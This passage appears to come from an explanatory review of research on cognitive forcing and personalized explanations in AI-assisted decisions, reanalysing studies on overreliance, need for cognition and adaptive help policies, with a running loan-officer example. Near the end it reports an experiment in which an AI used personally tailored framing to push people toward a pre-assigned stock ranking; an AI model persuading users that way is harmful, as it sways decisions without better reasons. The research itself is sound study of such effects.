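0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1

People may sometimes have rejected good advice. The loss of 5 points is a rough inference from rounded averages, and the true loss could easily be zero. If the loss is real, making people think first improves average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With a loan tool that errs on 2 percent of applications, the same effects would lower average accuracy by about 4.5 points. A bank might accept that if the tool's errors were much more expensive than the loan officers' own.

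Making people think first also takes time. A 30-second wait on each file would add 20 minutes to Paul's morning of forty files. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people worked more slowly when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

### Did people who enjoy thinking benefit more?

An intervention that helps people on average can still widen the gap between them if it mainly helps those who were already doing well. Buçinca and colleagues call this an intervention-generated inequality. To check for it, they measured need for cognition with four questions and split the sample at the median. Overall, high scorers got both choices right 44 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for low scorers.

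The table shows what each group did when the AI was wrong. The first figure in each cell is for immediate advice and the second for forcing.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the main source | 8 → 29 percent | 9 → 26 percent |
| Both choices right | 2 → 11 percent | 3 → 6 percent |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77 → 57 percent | 50 → 37 percent |
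| Chose a different wrong ingredient | 16 → 15 percent | 38 → 39 percent |

Both high and low scorers on need for cognition became significantly better at finding the main source. But only high scorers became significantly better at getting both choices right, and only they chose the AI's wrong ingredient significantly less often. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that making people think first benefited high scorers more. However, they tested each group separately and report no test of whether the gains differed between the groups.

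We can estimate that difference from their figures. High scorers gained 21 points in finding the main source and low scorers gained 17, a difference of 4 points. Each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 4 points. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference between the gains is

√(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8 points

The difference is only half its standard error. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from low scorers gaining about 12 points more to high scorers gaining about 20 points more.

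For getting both choices right, the gains were 9 and 3 points, a difference of 6. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference has one of

√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

This difference is 1.5 times its standard error (p is about .13). It could be real, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in eight such experiments. Another table in the paper puts low scorers at 7 percent under forcing instead of 6, which would make the difference slightly smaller.

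Assuming independence is reasonable when comparing high scorers with low scorers, because they are different people. It is less accurate within each group, because some participants used both an immediate and a forcing design. This makes little difference here, since the paper's test statistics account for the overlap and imply nearly the same standard errors.

Even if high scorers did gain more, they may not have been better at checking the AI. Under forcing, the two groups identified the main source about equally often. Among answers that did so, about 38 percent of high scorers' and 23 percent of low scorers' also had the best replacement. The AI's suggestions didn't help people choose that replacement, because they were meant to replace the wrong ingredient. Most of the apparent inequality therefore arose when people had to choose without useful advice, and high scorers may have done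 better there because they were more careful or knew more about food.

High scorers also overrelied more than low scorers when advice appeared immediately (77 versus 50 percent). But low scorers were no better at finding the main source. They more often chose a different wrong ingredient, possibly because they paid less attention to the advice or the meal. A person has to notice a suggestion to follow it, so a low overreliance rate can reflect carelessness as well as good judgment. Researchers should also report how often people answer correctly.

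This result also suggests that people who enjoy thinking are not always skeptical of AI. In Shaw and Nave's pooled puzzle experiments, people with higher need for cognition were less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. But in the meal experiment, high scorers who saw the AI's advice right away followed most of its errors.

High scorers also liked forcing less than immediate advice. On five-point scales, their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 with immediate advice to 3.56 with forcing, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Low scorers' trust stayed at 3.93, and their wish to use the system rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.86. By the same kind of calculation, the difference between the two groups' changes in wish to use the system has a p-value of about .05. The evidence that forcing affected the groups differently is a little stronger for liking than for benefit,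 but still weak.

People who enjoy effort may still dislike a 30-second wait. It mainly demands patience, and someone who was going to think anyway may see it as an obstacle. Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing designs in this analysis, so it does not show which one high scorers disliked.

Later papers tend to treat the unequal benefit as established. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that prompting people to reason for themselves affects users differently. The meal experiment is too imprecise to show this, though it may well be true.

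### Thinking first without learning

If forcing makes people examine the AI's reasons, they should also learn from them. Gajos and Mamykina tested this with the answer-first design in an experiment with 268 people, who again judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. People made better decisions after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. But they learned no more than people who had no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right (0.121 against 0.157 on the scale described earlier).

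People learned much more (0.354) when they answered without AI help and then read the same explanations as feedback, so the explanations themselves were not the problem. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take information from human experts more seriously than information from an AI, or pay more attention to feedback than to optional advice. The feedback also confirmed which answer was right, whereas people who saw the AI's advice had to decide whether to believe it.

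Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people more likely to follow their own judgment, without making them study the AI's reasoning. If so, the design should mainly help people whose first answers are good. Ines knows a lot about lending, so sticking to her first decision would often protect her from the tool's errors, but a trainee would gain nothing by sticking to a bad one.

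The explanation-only design described earlier, in which people did learn, is a stronger form of forcing because it gives them no answer to accept. High scorers learned more from it than low scorers, but Gajos and Mamykina did not test whether need for cognition moderated the effect. They also measured need for cognition in the answer-first experiment but did not report results by group. Because their AI was always correct, it is unclear whether people who get only an explanation would notice a false one.

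### Leaving part of the explanation out

A designer could also give people an incomplete explanation and leave them to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tried this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

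Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This is a problem for the theory behind partial explanations, because any extra thinking prompted by the missing part did not make up for the lost information. The result fits better with the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when the explanation made the errors easier to see.

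De Jong and colleagues also report that people high in need for cognition benefited more from AI explanations. That finding concerns explanations in general, so it doesn't show that forcing people to think increases inequality. Showing that would require a larger gap between high and low scorers with partial explanations than with full ones.

### Forcing people to question an AI's plan

In the meal experiments, people chose from a short list. Someone who uses AI to write a report has to judge pages of text, and may also see a plan of the steps the AI will follow. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions for such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. The researchers planted one error, such as a missing or irrelevant step, in each of three plans,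 and the draft repeated it.

Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then identified an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

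Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance the most. The group that did it had the lowest overreliance rate, and the what-if group had the highest. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that questioning assumptions works better than imagining failures, but does not establish that either exercise works better than none. The what-if exercise might even have done harm, perhaps by drawing attention away from the planted error.

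The researchers also tested whether the effect of the exercises depended on the person, a test Buçinca and colleagues did not report. They measured need for cognition, open-minded thinking, and familiarity with, use of and trust in AI tools. Letting the effects of such traits differ between the four groups did not significantly improve their model of who changed their rating (p = .08) or their model of whose feedback was accurate (p = .27).

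These results are only weak evidence that need for cognition makes no difference, because each test covered several traits at once. Suppose the terms for need for cognition alone gave a chi-squared value of 9. That would be significant, since the threshold is 7.8 with three degrees of freedom, one for each exercise. If the other four traits had no effect, their terms would add 12 degrees of freedom and, by chance, about 12 to the chi-squared value. The total of 21 would fall short of the 25 needed for significance with 15 degrees of freedom, so the combined test would not detect a real effect of need for cognition. The test of feedback accuracy had nine degrees of freedom, which suggests that it covered only three of the five traits.

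The model of accuracy also contradicts the raw data. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw data but has the lowest accuracy in the model, and the model reverses the difference between tasks with and without planted errors. This would happen if the researchers had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. People with higher need for cognition appear slightly more accurate in the model (p = .07), but if the codes were swapped, they were slightly less accurate. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether people who enjoy thinking are better at finding errors in an AI's plan.

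People writing with AI can also respond to forcing in ways a multiple-choice task does not allow. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to answer questions about a company's benefits and services accurately, using a reference document. An AI drafted answers, some of which contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the document. Forcing improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations.

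Some participants had already written a correct answer but added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Someone choosing an ingredient has to pick one answer, but someone writing an answer can keep both without deciding which is right. Forcing people to think of an answer first is of limited use if they can then add a wrong one from the AI.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Another way to make people think for themselves is to withhold advice in some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. Participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice from an AI. In one group, the AI always gave advice. In the other, it told people that it would offer advice only when this would be highly valuable, then gave none on two decisions in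 the middle of the experiment. The researchers actually chose those two decisions at random.

The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice. The results depended on how much people thought they knew about finance.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves more expert (top 30 percent) | 38.2 percent switched | 53.3 percent switched |
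| Everyone else | 73.4 percent switched | 68.1 percent switched |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 points among self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among the others. Wolczynski and colleagues tested the difference between these effects and found it significant (p = .016), but the fall among the others was not significant by itself. So there is good evidence that abstention affected the two groups differently, but weaker evidence that it made anyone less likely to accept advice.

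Self-rated experts also found the AI's advice less mentally demanding when it sometimes abstained than when it always advised (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no change. When the AI always advised, self-rated experts whose first answers were wrong became less willing to accept its advice as the experiment went on. Abstention seems to have prevented this decline. Participants' accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict who responded well to abstention, so confidence may matter more here than skill.

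Because every recommendation in this experiment was sound, higher acceptance was good here, but the researchers could not measure overreliance. A design that makes confident people more receptive to good advice might also make them more receptive to bad advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues measured need for cognition with three questions but report no analysis of it, so their data could still be used to test whether it affects how people respond. Cau and Spano found that people who enjoy thinking tend to be more confident, so these people might respond like the self-rated experts. But they might not, since someone can enjoy thinking about money without claiming to know much about it.

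### Why the same design can fail different people

A forcing function can fail because people are unwilling to think, can't find the error, or were already checking the advice. The invented figures below show how each of these limits the benefit. The share of errors an officer catches is the chance that the officer checks the advice multiplied by the chance of finding an error when checking.

| Officer | Checks advice, without → with forcing | Finds an error when checking | Errors caught, without → with forcing |
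|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 20 → 80 percent | 50 percent | 10 → 40 percent |
| Unwilling | 20 → 25 percent | 50 percent | 10 → 12.5 percent |
| Unable to find the error | 20 → 80 percent | 5 percent | 1 → 4 percent |
| Already checking | 90 → 95 percent | 50 percent | 45 → 47.5 percent |

Forcing helps the first officer a great deal but adds no more than 3 points for any of the others. The officer who was already checking still catches the most errors, so a small gain from forcing does not mean someone is bad at the job.

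Unwilling users can comply without thinking. Paul could look at his phone during a 30-second wait or enter any answer to reveal the tool's recommendation. Paid participants have some reason to cooperate. In the writing experiment, for example, people examined the assumptions behind more steps than they had to. Customers, however, can stop using the product. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to tolerate more friction, but says people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

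More effort also does little for someone who doesn't know what to look for. In the meal experiment, people without AI help identified the main source of carbohydrates only 49 percent of the time on the meals that the AI got wrong, so many participants would have made a mistake even if forcing had completely removed the AI's influence. The chatbot puzzles suggested that recognizing a wrong answer depends partly on fluid intelligence, which a waiting period doesn't increase. Users who can't recognize a wrong answer need a clearer explanation, training or a second opinion.

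Forcing people to think before they accept AI advice adds work but little benefit for those who already check it. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried both exercises and the version without one. Two said they would prefer no exercise in their everyday tools, because the exercises interfered with their own way of reviewing and they already considered themselves critical of AI output. But people can be wrong about how critical they are. High scorers in the meal experiment might also have called themselves critical, yet they found the main source in only 8 percent of cases where immediate advice was wrong.

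Making people think before they accept AI advice could help those with a high need for cognition either more or less than others. They enjoy thinking, so they are probably more willing to use a pause well, which should increase the benefit. But they may also be more likely to check the advice without being forced, which should reduce it. The balance could differ between tasks, so even a well-measured result for decisions about meals might not hold for decisions about loans.

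A bank could find out why forcing fails for a particular officer by planting errors in old applications. It should first record how many the officer catches without forcing, since someone who catches most needs no prompting. If the officer misses errors both with and without forcing, the bank can tell the officer that a particular recommendation is wrong and ask why. An officer who then finds the error quickly has the skill but wasn't using it, while one who still can't find it needs something other than more time to think.

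## Can explanations be fitted to the person?

If one loan officer misses the tool's errors because he doesn't look for them and another because she can't recognize them, the bank might want the tool to help them in different ways. The tool could choose the help based on a trait, such as a need for cognition score, or on behavior, such as how often the officer accepts wrong recommendations. An algorithm could learn from past decisions which kind of help works best for each officer and application. Officers could also choose for themselves. Researchers have tried all four methods with some success, but few of their experiments can show that the success came from matching the help to the person.

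### When fitting beats one good design

Fitting explanations to a trait is worthwhile only if different designs are best for different people. A trait can change an explanation's effect even when the same design is best for everyone. The invented figures below are percentages of correct decisions.

| | Short explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 70 | 60 |
| High need for cognition | 70 | 75 |

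If the two groups are equally large, giving everyone the short version yields 70 percent correct answers, and giving each group the version it does better with yields 72.5 percent. But suppose high scorers got only 68 percent right with the detailed version. Then everyone should get the short version, even though need for cognition would still moderate the effect of detail, since low scorers would lose 10 points from it and high scorers only 2.

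Wrong labels reduce the gain further. If the tool labels a share q of each group correctly, the average in the table's example is 65 + 7.5q percent, so fitting beats the short version only if more than two thirds of the labels are right. With a four-question scale whose items correlate at one third, as in the earlier example, a median split puts about 80 percent of people in the right group, which reduces the gain from 2.5 points to about 1.

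An experiment on fitting explanations to people therefore needs to compare fitted explanations with the best single design. It also helps to give some people the design meant for the other group, because if they do just as well, there is no need to sort people into groups.

### Fitting to a measured trait

The most direct attempt to fit explanations to need for cognition involves a tutoring system that teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint problems, such as making a timetable without clashes. When a student's actions suggest poor learning, the system gives a hint, for example to use the "Reset" button less. Students can then press a button to find out why they got the hint, and can read up to six pages of text and charts.

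*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 students who could open explanations of the hints they received with 17 who got only the hints. The 24 students who opened at least one explanation trusted the hints more than the comparison group did and found them more helpful, but they didn't learn significantly more (49 percent of the possible improvement, against 45 percent). Among these 24, students with higher need for cognition looked at the explanations for longer, and the trait accounted for 28 percent of the variation in attention. Need for cognition did not significantly change the effect of explanations on learning, but conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized and diligent, did. Students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations than without, while students high in it learned less.

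The evidence for both links is weak. The researchers tested 11 traits and abilities and corrected for the number of outcomes but not the number of traits, so the learning tests had up to about a 43 percent chance of a false positive. The comparison also left out the six students who never opened an explanation, so students partly chose whether they were in the explanation group.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, used these results to redesign the system for students low in both traits, who seemed likely to skip explanations but to benefit from them. The first page of the explanation now opened with the hint. If students tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a box told them why it was worth reading and asked whether they were sure. This threshold was the median time that students high in need for cognition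 had spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

All the participants scored below the earlier study's median on both traits. The comparison group used the original version, with the button.

| | Original version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who got hints | 16 | 20 |
| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
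| Share of possible improvement achieved | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Students with the redesigned version also felt they better understood why they got hints in general (p = .04). Most of the effect seems to have come from opening the first page automatically. Ten students saw the box asking whether they were sure, and seven of them closed the explanation anyway. In the comparison group, nine students never opened an explanation, and three of them said they hadn't noticed the button. A more visible button might have helped those three, whatever their personality.

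The effect on learning is 2.9 standard deviations, which means that a student with the redesigned version would learn more than one with the original about 98 percent of the time. An effect this large needs replication. In the earlier study, having no explanations barely made a difference.

Bahel and colleagues also report that students who looked at the explanations longer learned more, with a correlation of .5 across both groups. But the redesigned group looked longer and learned more than the other group, by enough to produce a correlation of about .6 even if attention and learning were unrelated within each group. The correlation is therefore not evidence that reading the explanations caused the learning.

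The experiment also can't show that the redesign suits these students in particular, because nobody high in either trait took part. The system doesn't need a personality questionnaire if the redesign helps everyone, but one could be useful if the redesign harms conscientious students, as the earlier study suggests it might.

### Learning from data which help to give

A designer may not know in advance which kind of help suits whom. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) uses offline reinforcement learning to find out. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The offline version learns from data the researchers have already collected, so users don't have to put up with its early mistakes. The result is a policy, a rule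 that gives the best action for each situation.

The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do Pilates rather than running. On 24 questions, the researchers randomly varied the help that people got from a simulated AI. These were the four possible actions:

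- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed both

They defined the state at each question by five variables: the person's need for cognition (low or high), the concept that decided the question (exercise intensity, goal, safety or medical condition), whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that concept so far, and how well they had done on three questions at the start without help. The concept has four possible values and the other variables have two each, which makes 64 states.

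The reward for giving a certain kind of help was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is scored the same way for a later question on the same concept, answered without help. The weight λ sets the policy's goal, from only immediate accuracy at λ = 0 to only learning at λ = 1.

The algorithm, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward action a brings in state s. It goes through the recorded decisions one by one and moves the estimate toward what happened:

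Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each decision moves the estimate. The term with γ adds the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, so the algorithm can account for later rewards. For the accuracy policy, the researchers set γ to 0. Suppose the estimate for some state and action is 0.60 and α is 0.1. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. After many passes through the data, the estimate settles near the share of correct answers, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

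The data were sparse for this purpose, with 3,408 decisions (24 from each of 142 people) spread over 256 combinations of state and action, or about 13 for each. A percentage based on 13 decisions has a standard error of up to 14 points, so chance probably determined the choice of help in many states. The broad patterns are more reliable. The accuracy policy mostly showed a recommendation and explanation when the AI was right, and often withheld help when it was wrong. The learning policy gave explanations without recommendations more often to people low in need for cognition than to people high in it.

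To check whether the trait mattered, Buçinca and colleagues reassigned the "low" and "high" labels at random 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. The real labels produced an unusually large difference between the two groups' learning policies (p = .002), but not between their accuracy policies (p = .10).

The researchers then tested the policies on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both experiments, the accuracy policy led to more correct decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation, for both low and high scorers. With this policy, high scorers in the first experiment got 75 percent right, slightly better than the AI alone at 71 percent, and low scorers in the second got 77 percent right, slightly better than the AI's 73 percent.

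Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, low scorers learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = .02), but not more than people who always got a recommendation and explanation. In the larger experiment, the choice of policy did not significantly affect learning in either group.

Personality probably contributed little to the gains in accuracy. The policies had information about whether the AI was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Everyone who got a learned policy got the one for their own need for cognition group, so the experiments can't show whether low scorers would have done worse with the high scorers' policy.

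In the project's original data, low scorers pressed the button only 21 percent of the time, against 52 percent for high scorers. For low scorers, the button therefore worked much like no help, which may explain why the accuracy policy sometimes gave it to them when the AI was wrong. The button revealed both a recommendation and an explanation, so we can't tell which one people wanted.

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) present Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for each person as they work. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different kinds of support and increasingly favors those that work best in a given situation. Modiste doesn't need a trait label for the person, but they may first have to make a number of decisions with unsuitable support.

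### Adapting to overreliance

A tool can test how people behave instead of asking them what they are like. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) reused the task of prescribing medicines to aliens and added probe questions, on which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. In their first experiment, with 147 people, answers to two probes identified with 92 percent accuracy which participants were in the half that overrelied more. Adding need for cognition, openness or response time didn't improve the accuracy.

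The figure may be too favorable. The paper's introduction describes it as predicting later behavior, but according to the methods section, people were classified by their answers in the whole first half of the session, which would include the probes.

In the second experiment, 526 people answered two probes, which took about six minutes on average, and then got one of four policies. The policy for overreliers showed the AI's advice immediately when the AI was certain and withheld it when the AI was uncertain. The policy for everyone else almost always showed advice immediately. The experiment gave some people the policy for their own group and others the policy for the other group. The table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate people were than the AI.

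| Policy | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person | +3 | +5 |
| Meant for the other group | −3 | +8 |
| Advice always shown immediately | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the fitted policy than with any of the other three, while other participants did about equally well with all four. Across all participants, accuracy was no higher with the fitted policy than with always showing advice immediately.

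These figures also suggest a simpler solution, which is to give everyone the same policy. Overreliers did best when the tool withheld uncertain advice, and the others also did well under that rule (+8), even though it was the mismatched policy for them. Averaged across the groups by size, people would have scored about 6 points above the AI if everyone had this policy, compared with 4 if each group had the policy fitted to it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no reason in these data to prefer two policies to one. The others also worked faster under the mismatched policy than under their own (40 against 51 seconds per alien) and found the AI more helpful. As in the exercise experiments, though, the simulated AI was "uncertain" exactly when it was wrong, so withholding advice would work less well in practice.

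Overreliers had lower need for cognition in the first experiment (p = .038), but the difference was not significant in the larger second experiment (p = .13). They scored clearly lower on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other opinions, which Swaroop and colleagues measured only in the second experiment.

Adapting the AI's help to people can also change how they use it, so a label that was right after six minutes can be wrong after twenty. Among those who had not overrelied on the probes, people with the fitted policy later followed 41 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 18 percent for people who got a random mix of help. The researchers suggest that people who saw a variety of help learned to check the AI's advice, while those who switched early to constant recommendations often did not.

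### Letting people choose

A button or setting lets people open an explanation without being measured or labelled, and stop when they have read enough. In the first tutoring study, students who opened an explanation looked at about three pages each time. They mostly read about why they had got a hint, and nobody opened the page with the most technical detail.

The weakness of letting people choose is that they choose by interest, which may not match what would help them. Bahel and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches. Their comparison group could choose whether to open the explanation, while the redesigned version opened it automatically. The students who could choose mostly read little of it, and they learned less than the other group. Two of them spent a very long time on the later pages but still learned little.

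Students tended to find the redesigned explanations, which appeared automatically, more distracting and confusing, although these differences were not significant. By the fourth hint, nobody looked at the first page for more than about five seconds. Bahel and colleagues suggest showing explanations automatically at first, then moving them behind a button once a student's attention declines. Everyone would then see at least one explanation before deciding whether to read more. This approach needs no questionnaire and would be easy to test in a loan tool.

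### Explanations rewritten for the reader

The methods so far choose among prepared explanations, but a language model can write a new one for each reader. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes, as design principles, that systems adjust vocabulary, depth and language to the user, based on settings or on inferences from behavior, and give less detail when the user is short of time. Trials of the idea have had mixed results.

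In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level identified it correctly for about 50 percent of the explanations, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. For explanations the researchers collected from websites, the figure was 79 percent. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be at high school level. The researchers used a June 2023 version of the model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

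*Mind the Prompt* (2026) found a similar problem in a later trial. A language model explained plans for construction and farming tasks to different kinds of readers, such as experts and people with no expertise. Participants matched 50 percent of the construction explanations and 62 percent of the farming ones to the right kind of reader. The explanations still seemed to support understanding, so it is unclear how much the tailoring contributed.

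In an exploratory analysis, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model gave learners no advantage over working alone, even though other language models had rated the explanations highly. Short explanations by human experts helped only learners who had done well at the start. The model's explanations were longer and better organized, and may have taken more effort to read than the task was worth.

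Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a longer trial, but with relationship advice rather than explanations of AI output. For five days, 992 people talked to a language model that had a survey-based profile of them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or neither. The survey measured need for cognition, and the profile put the score into words, such as "likes mental challenges". Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people more than personalization did. Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Because the profile combined many traits with facts about people's lives, the trial can't show what the need for cognition score contributed.

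### Labels, privacy and influence

The simplest argument against fitting explanations to traits is that the traits predict too little. The broad tests described earlier found few useful characteristics, and one of the papers warned of a "rabbit hole of personalization". Khadar and colleagues add that much of the evidence for trait effects comes from teaching and entertainment and may not carry over to serious decisions. Cau and Spano's null result for loan decisions fits this concern.

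Supporters of adaptive help can reply that it doesn't have to depend on personality. According to Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, Buçinca and her colleagues want support that adjusts to the situation as well as to the person. This is a good argument for considering the AI's reliability and the user's knowledge, but it does little to justify a tool that relies on a need for cognition score.

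Labeling people can also harm those who get fewer explanations as a result. Conati and colleagues suggest that the tutoring system might withhold explanations from highly conscientious students and discourage weaker readers from opening them, based on a comparison of groups of 24 and 17 students. Someone who gets fewer explanations has fewer chances to learn from them, and may later seem to confirm the label. The same could happen to loan officers if a bank used a policy that rewards only immediate accuracy.

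But a label can also lead a system to offer more help. The redesigned tutor gave additional encouragement to students who were likely to skip explanations, and the learning policy gave low scorers more of the help that earlier research had linked to learning. Conati and colleagues also propose explanations with less text and more graphics for weaker readers, which seems better than discouraging them. A reasonable safeguard is to let the label determine only what appears first and keep the full explanation available to everyone.

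Privacy is harder to protect, because methods that avoid questionnaires often involve closer monitoring. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that infers a user's expertise from keystrokes and the wording of each question. Loan officers may not know that their typing reveals anything, and a manager could use the inferences in a promotion decision. A questionnaire is more open, but officers who expect the bank to see their answers have a reason to claim to love complex problems. Probe questions need much less information, since two answers may be enough, but they require the tool to give wrong advice on purpose. A bank should therefore use them only on old applications and tell officers that it does so.

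People's preferences can also conflict with what helps them. A tool that learned from ratings might drop the tutor's automatic explanations because students found them distracting, even if students learned more with them. But the two don't always conflict. In the first exercise experiment, each need for cognition group put more trust in the policy that had helped it most than in constant recommendations. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports that explanations in ordinary language gave the best performance and also matched most people's preferences. Its experiments compare choosing explanations by preference, by performance or by a balance of the two, and also test giving everyone ordinary language. If giving everyone ordinary language works as well as the other methods, there is little conflict to resolve.

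People may also not realize how much a tailored explanation sways them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks that were about equally good, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their values and circumstances without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

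With this framing, 59 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent without it, and people's rankings moved closer to the AI's. They noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Telling people that an explanation is tailored may therefore not protect them. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise seemed easier to sway.

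Rahman and colleagues recommend showing users the AI's goals and how it uses personal information, letting them control the personalization, and measuring changes in their decisions as well as their ratings. A loan tool could also adapt only the length and vocabulary of an explanation and give every officer the same reasons in the same order. To test this, the bank could compare how many planted errors officers catch with the tailored and the standard wording. If officers accept more wrong recommendations with the tailored wording, the tailoring has made the tool more persuasive without making its reasons easier to judge.
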